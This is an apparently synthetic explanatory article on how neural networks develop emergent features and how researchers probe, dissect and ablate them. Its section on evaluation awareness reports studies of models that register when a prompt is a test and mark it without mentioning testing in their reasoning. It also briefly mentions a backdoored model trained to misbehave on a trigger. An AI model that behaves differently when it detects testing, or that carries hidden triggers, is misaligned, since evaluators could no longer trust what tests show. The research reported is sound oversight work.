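# How neural networks come to detect things they were never trained to detect

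## What it means to detect something without being trained to

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The people who run the training choose the examples and the measure of success, but not what the units in the middle layers respond to, and those units often respond to things nobody specified. For example, networks trained to name scenes contain units that respond to particular objects, and networks trained to predict text track the length of the current line. Researchers have known of such cases for about as long as they have trained networks with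 several layers.

### The family-tree network

An early example, and still one of the clearest, is the network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They made two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each containing twelve people. The trees yield 104 statements such as "Colin, aunt, Jennifer", and the network had to supply the third term from the first two.

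The input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. The person units fed a group of six units, and the relationship units fed another group of six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. Because each person had a separate input unit, every pair of people was equally similar in the input, and nothing in it indicated that Colin was English or young.

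Training compared the actual activity *y* of each output unit with the desired activity *d* and summed the squared differences over all units and statements: E = ½ Σ (y − d)². For each weight, it calculated how E would change if the weight changed slightly, then moved the weight a small step in the direction that lowered E. The quantity that training raises or lowers in this way is called the *objective*. In effect, this objective contains only people's names.

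After 1,500 passes through 100 of the statements, the network completed all of them correctly. The weights leading into the six person units then showed that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The generation unit had an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation. Rumelhart and colleagues described these features as "not at all explicit" in the input or the output.

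*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), a companion paper on the same network, explains why the units came to detect these properties rather than others. Husbands and wives in these trees belong to the same generation. If one unit marks a person as old, and the relationship links people of the same age, the answer must be old too. This single rule applies to many statements. With only six units for 24 people, such rules are far more useful than a separate entry for each person.

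The same reasoning explains why none of the six person units encoded that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The network could do the task without it, because "aunt" already implies that the answer is a woman, whoever's aunt she is, and one of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship like "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex.

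The four statements left out of training tested whether the features were useful. The network got all four right in one run and three in a second run that started from different random weights. Four cases are very few, but a method that relied on direct correlations between input and output units would have done badly on them, because the right answer had never appeared with that person in training.

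A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that varies with some property of the input, as the generation unit's activity varied with generation. It is an *emergent feature* if no label, reward or instruction in training named that property. The family-tree network had one round of training, but most large networks now go through several. The first and largest is *pretraining*, which uses broad data and a general objective, such as predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on narrower data or with a new objective. For example, training the finished family-tree network further on who inherits from whom would be fine-tuning, and the generation unit would already be there when it began.

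### Units, directions and curves

In the family-tree network a feature could be a single unit, but in large networks it usually is not. A feature can also be a *direction*, which is a fixed mixture of many units, so that moving the activations along it corresponds to more or less of the property. Or it can be a curve. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from language models in which sentiment or the latitude of a place lies along a direction, the days of the week lie on a circle, and numbers lie on a spiral. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a curve suits a count because a single dimension is too few to keep the count's values distinct, while a separate dimension for every value is wasteful.

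Whether a feature looks like a direction in a network's activations can depend on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Simple linear tools could tell black stones from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the tools instead had to tell the stones of the player to move from the opponent's. The activations already contained the position of the stones, but in terms of whose they were rather than their color.

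Researchers do not agree on a definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a pattern as a feature only if it varies with a property and has a causal effect on the network's behaviour. A looser definition requires only that the pattern vary with the property, so any causal effect needs separate evidence.

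Single units are misleading partly because a network can store more features than it has units, which is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest instructive case, which has three features and two units. The activations of the two units can be plotted as a point on a plane. Feature A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120° apart. We read off a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting any negative result to zero.

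| Active features | Activations of the two units | Raw readings for A, B, C | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the reading is exact, because the interference from the overlap is always negative and the last step removes it. When two are active, each is read at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and no method of reading could distinguish that input from an empty one. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features are rare. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand, which is a small loss in exchange for a third feature.

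Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and it is less clear how closely large networks follow the same geometry. The first unit in the table rises with A and falls with both B and C, so a researcher looking for emergent features in that unit alone would find a confusing mixture, even though all three features can be read from the network.

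### Three meanings of "never trained to"

Saying that a network was never trained to detect a property can mean that no label identified the property, that no part of the objective rewarded detecting it, or that the training data contained nothing relevant to it. These claims are very different, but writers easily confuse them.

The family-tree network learned to detect generation without being trained to only in the weakest sense, that no label identified generation. Encoding generation lowered the error, so the objective rewarded it indirectly, and the statements about husbands and aunts contained information about it. The sex of the first person was also a property of the family trees, but encoding it did not lower the error, and no person unit encoded it.

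Most reported cases resemble generation in this respect. Barez and colleagues mention early studies of text-processing networks that found units for quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation, none of which had been labelled. But a network predicts what comes next better if it registers that a bracket is still open, and ordinary text is full of brackets. The sentiment and latitude directions are similar, since words of praise tend to appear near each other, as do names of neighbouring towns. Networks learn to detect such things through training, even though nobody labels them.

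Claims that the training data contained no relevant examples need particular care, because the data are so large that nobody has read them all. For example, large language models translated well although no one had deliberately given them translation examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports that the training text of Google's PaLM model accidentally included more than 30 million translation pairs, across at least 44 languages.

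Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much such accidents matter. They trained models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed two languages. Removing those documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Putting back only the documents that contained actual translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning in the various languages changed by at most 4%. Translation had looked untaught but depended heavily on a small amount of relevant data, while closely related abilities hardly depended on it. It would have been difficult to guess which abilities needed that data without running the experiment.

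A few cases seem to go beyond the missing label. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them, either by zeroing some values at random (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model answered correctly about 80% of the time or better, and most reached a perfect score. At the same strengths, the models still correctly answered easy questions about the content of either sentence, so they were not simply picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

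According to their technical reports, none of these models encountered either disturbance in training. Those reports are the only evidence, but if they are right, the training objective cannot have rewarded detecting either disturbance specifically. It may well have rewarded a more general sensitivity to things that do not fit. Still, detecting these disturbances is much closer to the strong reading of "never trained to" than detecting an open bracket is.

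### Four levels of evidence

What a study has actually established about a feature also varies. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a scale of six steps. Four coarser levels are enough to sort most of the evidence on emergent features:

1. *Decodable.* A researcher can recover the property from the activations, usually with a probe (a small model trained for that purpose) and on inputs that the probe has not met.
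2. *Used.* Removing or changing the feature changes what the network goes on to compute.
3. *Shown in behaviour.* The network's ordinary output varies reliably with the property, so that an observer can see it without looking inside.
4. *Reported.* Asked about the property, the network gives the right answer, and gives it because of the feature.

A model can detect a property in one sense but not in another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company trains a language model on recipes, some of them from mountain towns, where water boils at a lower temperature and food takes longer to cook. Early in training, a probe on the activations picks out the mountain recipes 95% of the time, but removing the direction it found changes none of the model's predictions, so the property is decodable but unused. Later, removing the same direction lowers the probability of "12 minutes" from 30% to 10%.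 The model now uses the feature, although "10 minutes" remains its top choice either way and the recipes it writes look the same as before. Later still, the property shows in the model's behaviour, because it writes "12 minutes" for mountain kitchens and "10" for the coast. Even then, it may still do no better than chance when asked whether a given recipe comes from the mountains.

Real networks can also encode information that has little effect on their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's broader category could be read from a model's activations. In one of the four models, Qwen3 14B, the relation was often reasonably easy to decode, but the directions that carried it had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe only to trials that a model had answered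 wrongly. The probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing, so the information had reached the last layer even though the output did not reflect it.

Reports are the hardest of the four to establish, because a model can answer correctly without using the feature. A model asked whether a text is in French, for example, can answer by processing the text again. For reports about a network's own internal state, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the answer be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The model must also have registered that state internally before putting it into words, and must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned that sentence in training does not meet these criteria.

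In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could decode from a model's activations with what the model itself could report, at different points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. Early in pretraining, the probe located the change 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe reached 37.2% even on a model with random weights, before any training, so some of what a probe finds doesn't depend on the model having learned anything. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers added the vector. Using a slightly later layer of the same finished model reduced its accuracy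 from 89.6% to 37.7%, so testing only that layer would have made the model seem barely able to report the change.

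## How researchers test whether a network is sensitive to a property

A probe can partly succeed even on an untrained network, as it did in the OLMo 3 experiment, so researchers need controls to interpret its accuracy. Even with good controls, a probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the network, and researchers need stronger methods to show that the network uses it.

### Linear probes and their controls

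A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer and ŷ is the predicted property. The researcher fits W and b on labelled examples while the network's weights stay fixed. For a quantity such as sentence length, g leaves Wh + b unchanged. For categories, it turns scores into probabilities. When there are two categories, W amounts to a single direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

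If a linear probe has high accuracy, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property or something correlated with it. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may partly be detecting the other. Accuracy can also be low even when the property is present, because a weighted sum can miss a property that lies along a curve. A probe with hidden layers can detect more complicated arrangements, but it may also compute a property that the network never computed.

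In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. Then they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb. Because these tags were random, a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

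A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned random tags almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

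The other standard control is the untrained baseline, which has the same architecture but random weights. Hewitt and Liang's version kept ELMo's trained representations of single words and randomised only the part that combines words into context. The linear probe gave these results:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
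| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can predict the real tags well just by identifying each word. The probe did worse on the random tags when it used ELMo's second layer than when it used the untrained network, which shows that word identity was harder to recover from the second layer. Since it did just as well on the real tags with either one, it was probably using something in the second layer that ELMo had computed from context. The real tags alone would have suggested that training had added almost nothing to that layer.

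Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the task fairly trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the same probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when the model's weights were random, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or networks.

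### Projections that nobody fits to the property

Researchers who follow a network through training usually fit a new probe at each stage. If accuracy rises, the property may have become more prominent in the activations, or the new probe may be using a better direction. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by drawing a direction a at random before training and recording q = a·h, the activations' position along it, at every stage. Because a never changes and was chosen without regard to the property, any change in how q relates to the property must come from the network.

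They trained networks on three image tasks and followed 256 such directions in each. The property was the size of the finished network's error on each input, which no label stated. For comparison, they fitted ordinary linear probes to predict the same error. The table shows the share of the variation in error that each method predicted on new images, before and after training.

| Task | Fixed directions | Fitted probe |
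|---|---|---|
| Estimating which way surfaces face | 2.8% → 6.4% | 9.7% → 19.0% |
| Filling in a missing part of an image | 0.1% → 0.5% | 6.4% → 20.1% |
| Sorting images into 100 classes | about 0% → about 0% | 0.5% → 18.9% |

In the classification task, information about difficulty became available during training, but only along directions a researcher would have to search for. A flat result along fixed directions is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information. A rise along fixed directions is more convincing than a rise in a fitted probe's accuracy, although the amounts here are small.

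In a stricter version, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk removed the part of the activations h that affects the network's output. If U holds the weights of the last layer, this part is Ph, where P = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁺U and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. This left (I − P)h. Changing this remainder alone does not change the output, so the training error does not directly shape it. Information about difficulty still built up there. The share of error that the fixed directions could predict rose from 1.7% to 5.2% for surfaces and from 0.1% to 1.0% for missing parts.

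### Network Dissection

Probes and random directions usually combine many units. Network Dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) presented in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tests single units of an image network instead. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. Collect images in which people have marked the regions that show each concept. The collection covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.
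2. Run every image through the network and record each unit's activation at every location in the image.
3. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
4. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
5. Divide the area where the marked region and the concept's region overlap by the total area that they cover together, summing both over all images.
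6. Count the unit as a detector for the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps occupy 800 pixels, and the two regions share 200. Together they cover 1,600 pixels, so the score is 200/1,600, or 0.125. This is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. The cut-off is lenient. Zhou and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people whether the automatic labels matched what the units responded to. In the last convolutional layer of the network they checked, 71% of the votes said the labels matched, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figure for automatic labels was only 37%.

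Zhou and colleagues then tested whether random mixtures of units would match concepts as well as single units do. They rotated the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. After a rotation, each new "unit" is a mixture of all the old ones, but no information is lost. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also retrained the upper layers of a similar network, and accuracy was almost the same with rotated activations (51.7%) as with unrotated ones (51.9%).

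Single units had come to match human concepts far better than random mixtures of units did, although the network's accuracy didn't depend on this. Finding few detectors therefore doesn't show that a network contains less information, since the information may be spread across units. In another of their experiments, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. The method can also miss a detector if its concept isn't labelled in the images.

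### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher does not have to name a property in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In the usual version, it first computes z = σ(W₁h + b), where each number in z gives the strength of one dictionary entry and σ typically sets negative values to zero. It then adds up the entries' directions in those strengths to obtain ĥ, an approximation of h. Training lowers

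‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If three features share two units, as in the earlier example of superposition, the ideal dictionary has three entries whose directions are 120° apart.

The researcher then looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and proposes a meaning for it. This can reveal properties that nobody thought to test for, but the dictionary is only one possible description of the activations. According to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary may hardly ever activate, and several entries may represent the same concept. A specific entry can also replace a general one on some inputs. For instance, an entry for dogs might stay inactive on poodles because a separate entry for poodles activates instead. Two autoencoders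 trained on the same activations from different random starting weights may also find different features. An entry is therefore a good candidate for a feature, but the absence of an entry does not show that the network lacks that feature.

### Removing and replacing activations

To learn whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and watch what happens. Ablation removes the feature. If w is the direction that a probe found, the altered activations are

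h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

In a layer with two units, the direction to remove might be w = (1, 1). For an input with activations h = (3, 1), h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so we subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1). An input with activations (5, 3) also becomes (1, −1). The two inputs differed only along w, so later layers now process them identically. If the network then does worse on a task, the removed direction contributed to its performance on that task. If a property occupies several directions, researchers fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat with a new probe.

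If performance stays the same after researchers remove a direction associated with a property, the network may still have been using the property, because other directions or routes through the network can carry the same information. If performance drops, the removal may have taken out other information encoded in the same direction.

Substitution, usually called activation patching, replaces a feature's value with its value from another input. For example, a researcher can run a language model on "The keys near the door" and save the part of the activations that a probe uses to tell singular from plural. The researcher then inserts that part while the model processes "The key near the door". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, that part carries information about grammatical number that the model uses.

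Ablation tests whether the network needs a feature, while substitution tests whether changing the feature is enough to change the output. Substitution is usually more informative because researchers can check for a specific predicted change, not just worse performance. But they must choose the layer, the position in the text and the directions to replace, and a poor choice can hide a real effect. A successful substitution also does not explain how the network computed the feature.

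### Hits and false alarms

For yes-or-no properties, researchers often report a detector's *hit rate*, the share of positive cases it flags. The hit rate is informative only alongside the *false-alarm rate*, the share of negative cases the detector flags, because a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to tell questions from standard AI tests apart from requests that people had typed to a chatbot. The probe flagged 98.8% of the test questions and none of the ordinary requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in the format of a test, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe flagged 94.5% of the rewritten requests.

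In a set of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are real test questions and 900 are rewritten requests, a probe with these rates would flag about 99 of the tests and 850 of the requests. Only about one flag in ten would be correct, which is no better than picking prompts at random. Because the hit rate was the same in both comparisons, the problem was visible only when the negative cases were rewritten requests.

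Most probes output a score, and the researcher decides how high it must be to count as a "yes". Lowering that threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. To avoid depending on one threshold, many studies report the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means the probe separates the cases but tends to score the negative ones higher.

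A direction can have a high AUROC without representing the property the researcher had in mind. Barez and colleagues describe a model that its developers had trained to misbehave whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. Researchers built a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it separated prompts with the trigger from those without it at an AUROC above 0.99. They thought the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

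### Do language models register that a prompt is a test?

Developers test language models before release and expect them to behave similarly afterwards. A model might not if it responds differently to prompts that look like tests, so several groups have looked for this sensitivity, which they call *evaluation awareness*. Pretraining does not label any text as a test of the model, but exam questions and conversations continue in different ways, so a network that distinguishes them can predict text better.

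Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described ordinary use or a test, as in "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' activations to get one direction per layer. They then checked whether the positions of activations along each direction separated real user prompts from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

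The models' outputs rarely gave any sign of this. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 outputs per model on MASK questions and had another language model rate how clearly each one indicated that the model was being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs got the lowest rating, meaning no sign at all. The prompts that scored as most test-like inside a model did not reliably lead it to mention testing. The correlation between the internal scores and the output ratings never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models random directions did as well or better.

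The low rate of mentions depended on strict instructions to the rater. With looser instructions, the rater gave positive scores to 57–67% of the outputs from fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers also released earlier stages of its training. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs, drawn from four models, that had received opposite scores under the two sets of instructions. Only four of these outputs explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role the prompt had assigned to the model, so the looser instructions mainly produced false alarms.

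The separation was already present in the Olmo base models, which had only been pretrained. The first stage of fine-tuning strengthened it and changed its direction somewhat, and later stages barely altered it.

Larger models do not necessarily separate tests from ordinary use more clearly. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested eleven models and found AUROCs between 0.586 and 0.873. In Google's Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but answered correctly only 50.8% of the time, close to chance, and 40% of its answers were unusable. In the two largest Qwen 2.5 models, the separation was clearest within the first few layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent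 the context earlier and more abstractly. But surface cues such as wording and layout would also be easy to detect in those layers, so the finding is only weak evidence for this interpretation.

Devbunova's experiment used tests and ordinary requests, each in both a test format and a casual one, to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The table shows how often differently trained probes flagged each kind of prompt as a test.

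| Training of the probe | Test, test format | Test, casual format | Request, casual format | Request, test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and format always matched | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Both formats for both purposes | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the training prompts. Formality does not explain it either, because rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout produced almost no false alarms.

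The second probe seems to show that the activations also contain the purpose of a prompt. However, all the casual tests were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collection instead. Such lines also give a reader little reason to suspect a test. The study covered only one model.

Heidari and colleagues built their direction from pairs with matching content and style, so these results don't simply overturn theirs. But format may still account for much of the separation they found, because they evaluated the direction on user prompts and MASK questions, which differ in topic, style and length. Testing their direction on Devbunova's rewritten requests would help show whether it does.

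A more basic problem with all three studies is that they label a prompt by where it came from, which does not show whether the model registered it as a test. What a model says is also an unreliable guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A drop in mentions therefore need not mean a drop in sensitivity. But without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the higher hit rate partly reflects a greater readiness to call anything a test.

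Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that labels the prompts it takes to be tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they take a prompt to be a test. Further training removed almost all discussion of testing from the model's written reasoning. The finished model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. It also added the symbol to 14.8% of its answers to real user prompts. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where the original model had commented on being evaluated for its behaviour. The symbol therefore seems to depend more on whether a prompt resembles an exam question than on the prompt's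 purpose.

They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools built on the original model. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. A method that translates activations into the words they make more likely reached 0.717, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. These are the best results from many combinations of tool and position in the text, so they probably overstate the tools' accuracy somewhat. The direction built with Heidari and colleagues' method had a median of 0.485, no better than chance.

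Some of the higher scores were also suspect. In one set, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best linear probe did well on this set and on real user prompts, but was close to chance on the other two sets. These weak results are more informative because exam-like cues ought to be among the easier things to detect. But the tools came from the original model, and fine-tuning may have moved the relevant directions, as it did in Olmo 3.

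## Detectors that form because the task needs them

In the simplest case, a network develops an emergent feature because that feature is a useful step towards the answer that training rewards, as a person's generation was in the family-tree network. Much larger networks trained on photographs, text and speech show the same pattern, and several groups have proved theorems about when it must occur.

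### Object detectors in a scene classifier

A network that has to tell bedrooms from bookshops could detect beds and bookcases. It could also use textures, colours or overall layout, so nobody could be sure in advance that it would detect objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) compared two networks with the same architecture. One learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, using labels that named only the scene, and the other learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object.

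Researchers tested which parts of an image a scene-classification network depended on. They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects and repeatedly removed whichever object least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. In the smallest versions of bedroom photographs that the network still classified correctly, the bed remained in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%.

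Next they examined single units. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly and covered small patches at about 5,000 positions in each image to find the region the unit responded to. Paid workers then looked at 60 of these regions per unit, named what they had in common, and marked any that did not fit. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Another tally by the same group found 151 such units in the scene network and only 59 in the object network.

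The network trained on objects had fewer object detectors, but more of its units responded to parts of objects. Parts help a network name an object, just as objects help it name a scene.

The kinds of objects that the units detected also fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues used the human outlines to count how many scene categories each kind of object was the best clue to. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object, while the object's frequency in the photographs had a correlation of only 0.54. Walls, for example, are common but reveal little about which room is shown, because almost every indoor photograph contains one.

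The detectors varied in quality. When Zhou and colleagues used them to find objects in photographs, the average precision (a score that is higher when a detector ranks true cases above false ones) was 81.1% for beds but 22.9% for fireplaces. Nearly half of the units in that layer did not detect objects at all. In MIT News' *Object recognition for free*, Antonio Torralba, one of the researchers, suggested that some of these units may detect objects badly, that others may detect pieces we have no names for, or that the network may not have finished learning.

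*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* applied Network Dissection to a similar scene classifier at different points in training. Detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the photographs.

To find out whether a scene classifier uses its object detectors, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) measured how removing units changed its accuracy on each class. Removing the four units most important for ski resorts, out of 512 in the layer, lowered its accuracy at judging whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only the 20 most important units for a class and removing the other 492 lowered accuracy on that class by 3.6%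 on average.

Because the researchers picked the units by their effect on the class, removing them was bound to lower its accuracy. But it took only a few units to do so, and accuracy on the other classes fell little. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing the five most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, while removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. The network therefore uses these units, and uses different ones for different scenes.

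### A sentiment unit from predicting characters

Predicting the next letter of a text seems less closely related to sentiment than recognising a bedroom is to recognising beds. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. The network read the text one byte at a time (for English, usually one character), updated a running summary of the text so far, and predicted the next byte.

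After the network had trained for a month, they fitted a linear classifier to its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favoured using few units. On film reviews from IMDB, one unit's values fell into two clearly separated groups, and a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

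The objective rewards such a unit because tone helps predict the next character. Suppose a review so far reads "What a w". An angry reviewer will probably continue with "waste" and a happy one with "wonderful", so a network that tracks the tone can better predict whether "a" or "o" comes next. A review contains many such points, and the tone usually stays the same from one to the next.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated new reviews. The high value produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", while the low value produced complaints about broken and missing goods, with occasional praise. The unit therefore affects the text as well as tracking its tone.

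Both results leave open whether the other 4,095 units also carried information about sentiment. The gap between 92.30% and 92.88% measures how much they added to the sentiment unit, and they could have duplicated much of its information. Fitting a new classifier to the other units alone would have settled this. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025), which re-examined the sentiment unit, also urges caution about interpreting features through single neurons.

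The result also depended on the training text, which Radford and colleagues had chosen because it resembled the reviews they meant to test. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews, their method reached 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%. It matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). On reviews of local businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all 598,000, it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. Radford and colleagues thought this was partly because hospitality and atmosphere matter for businesses but hardly come up in product reviews.

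### Background noise in a speech recogniser

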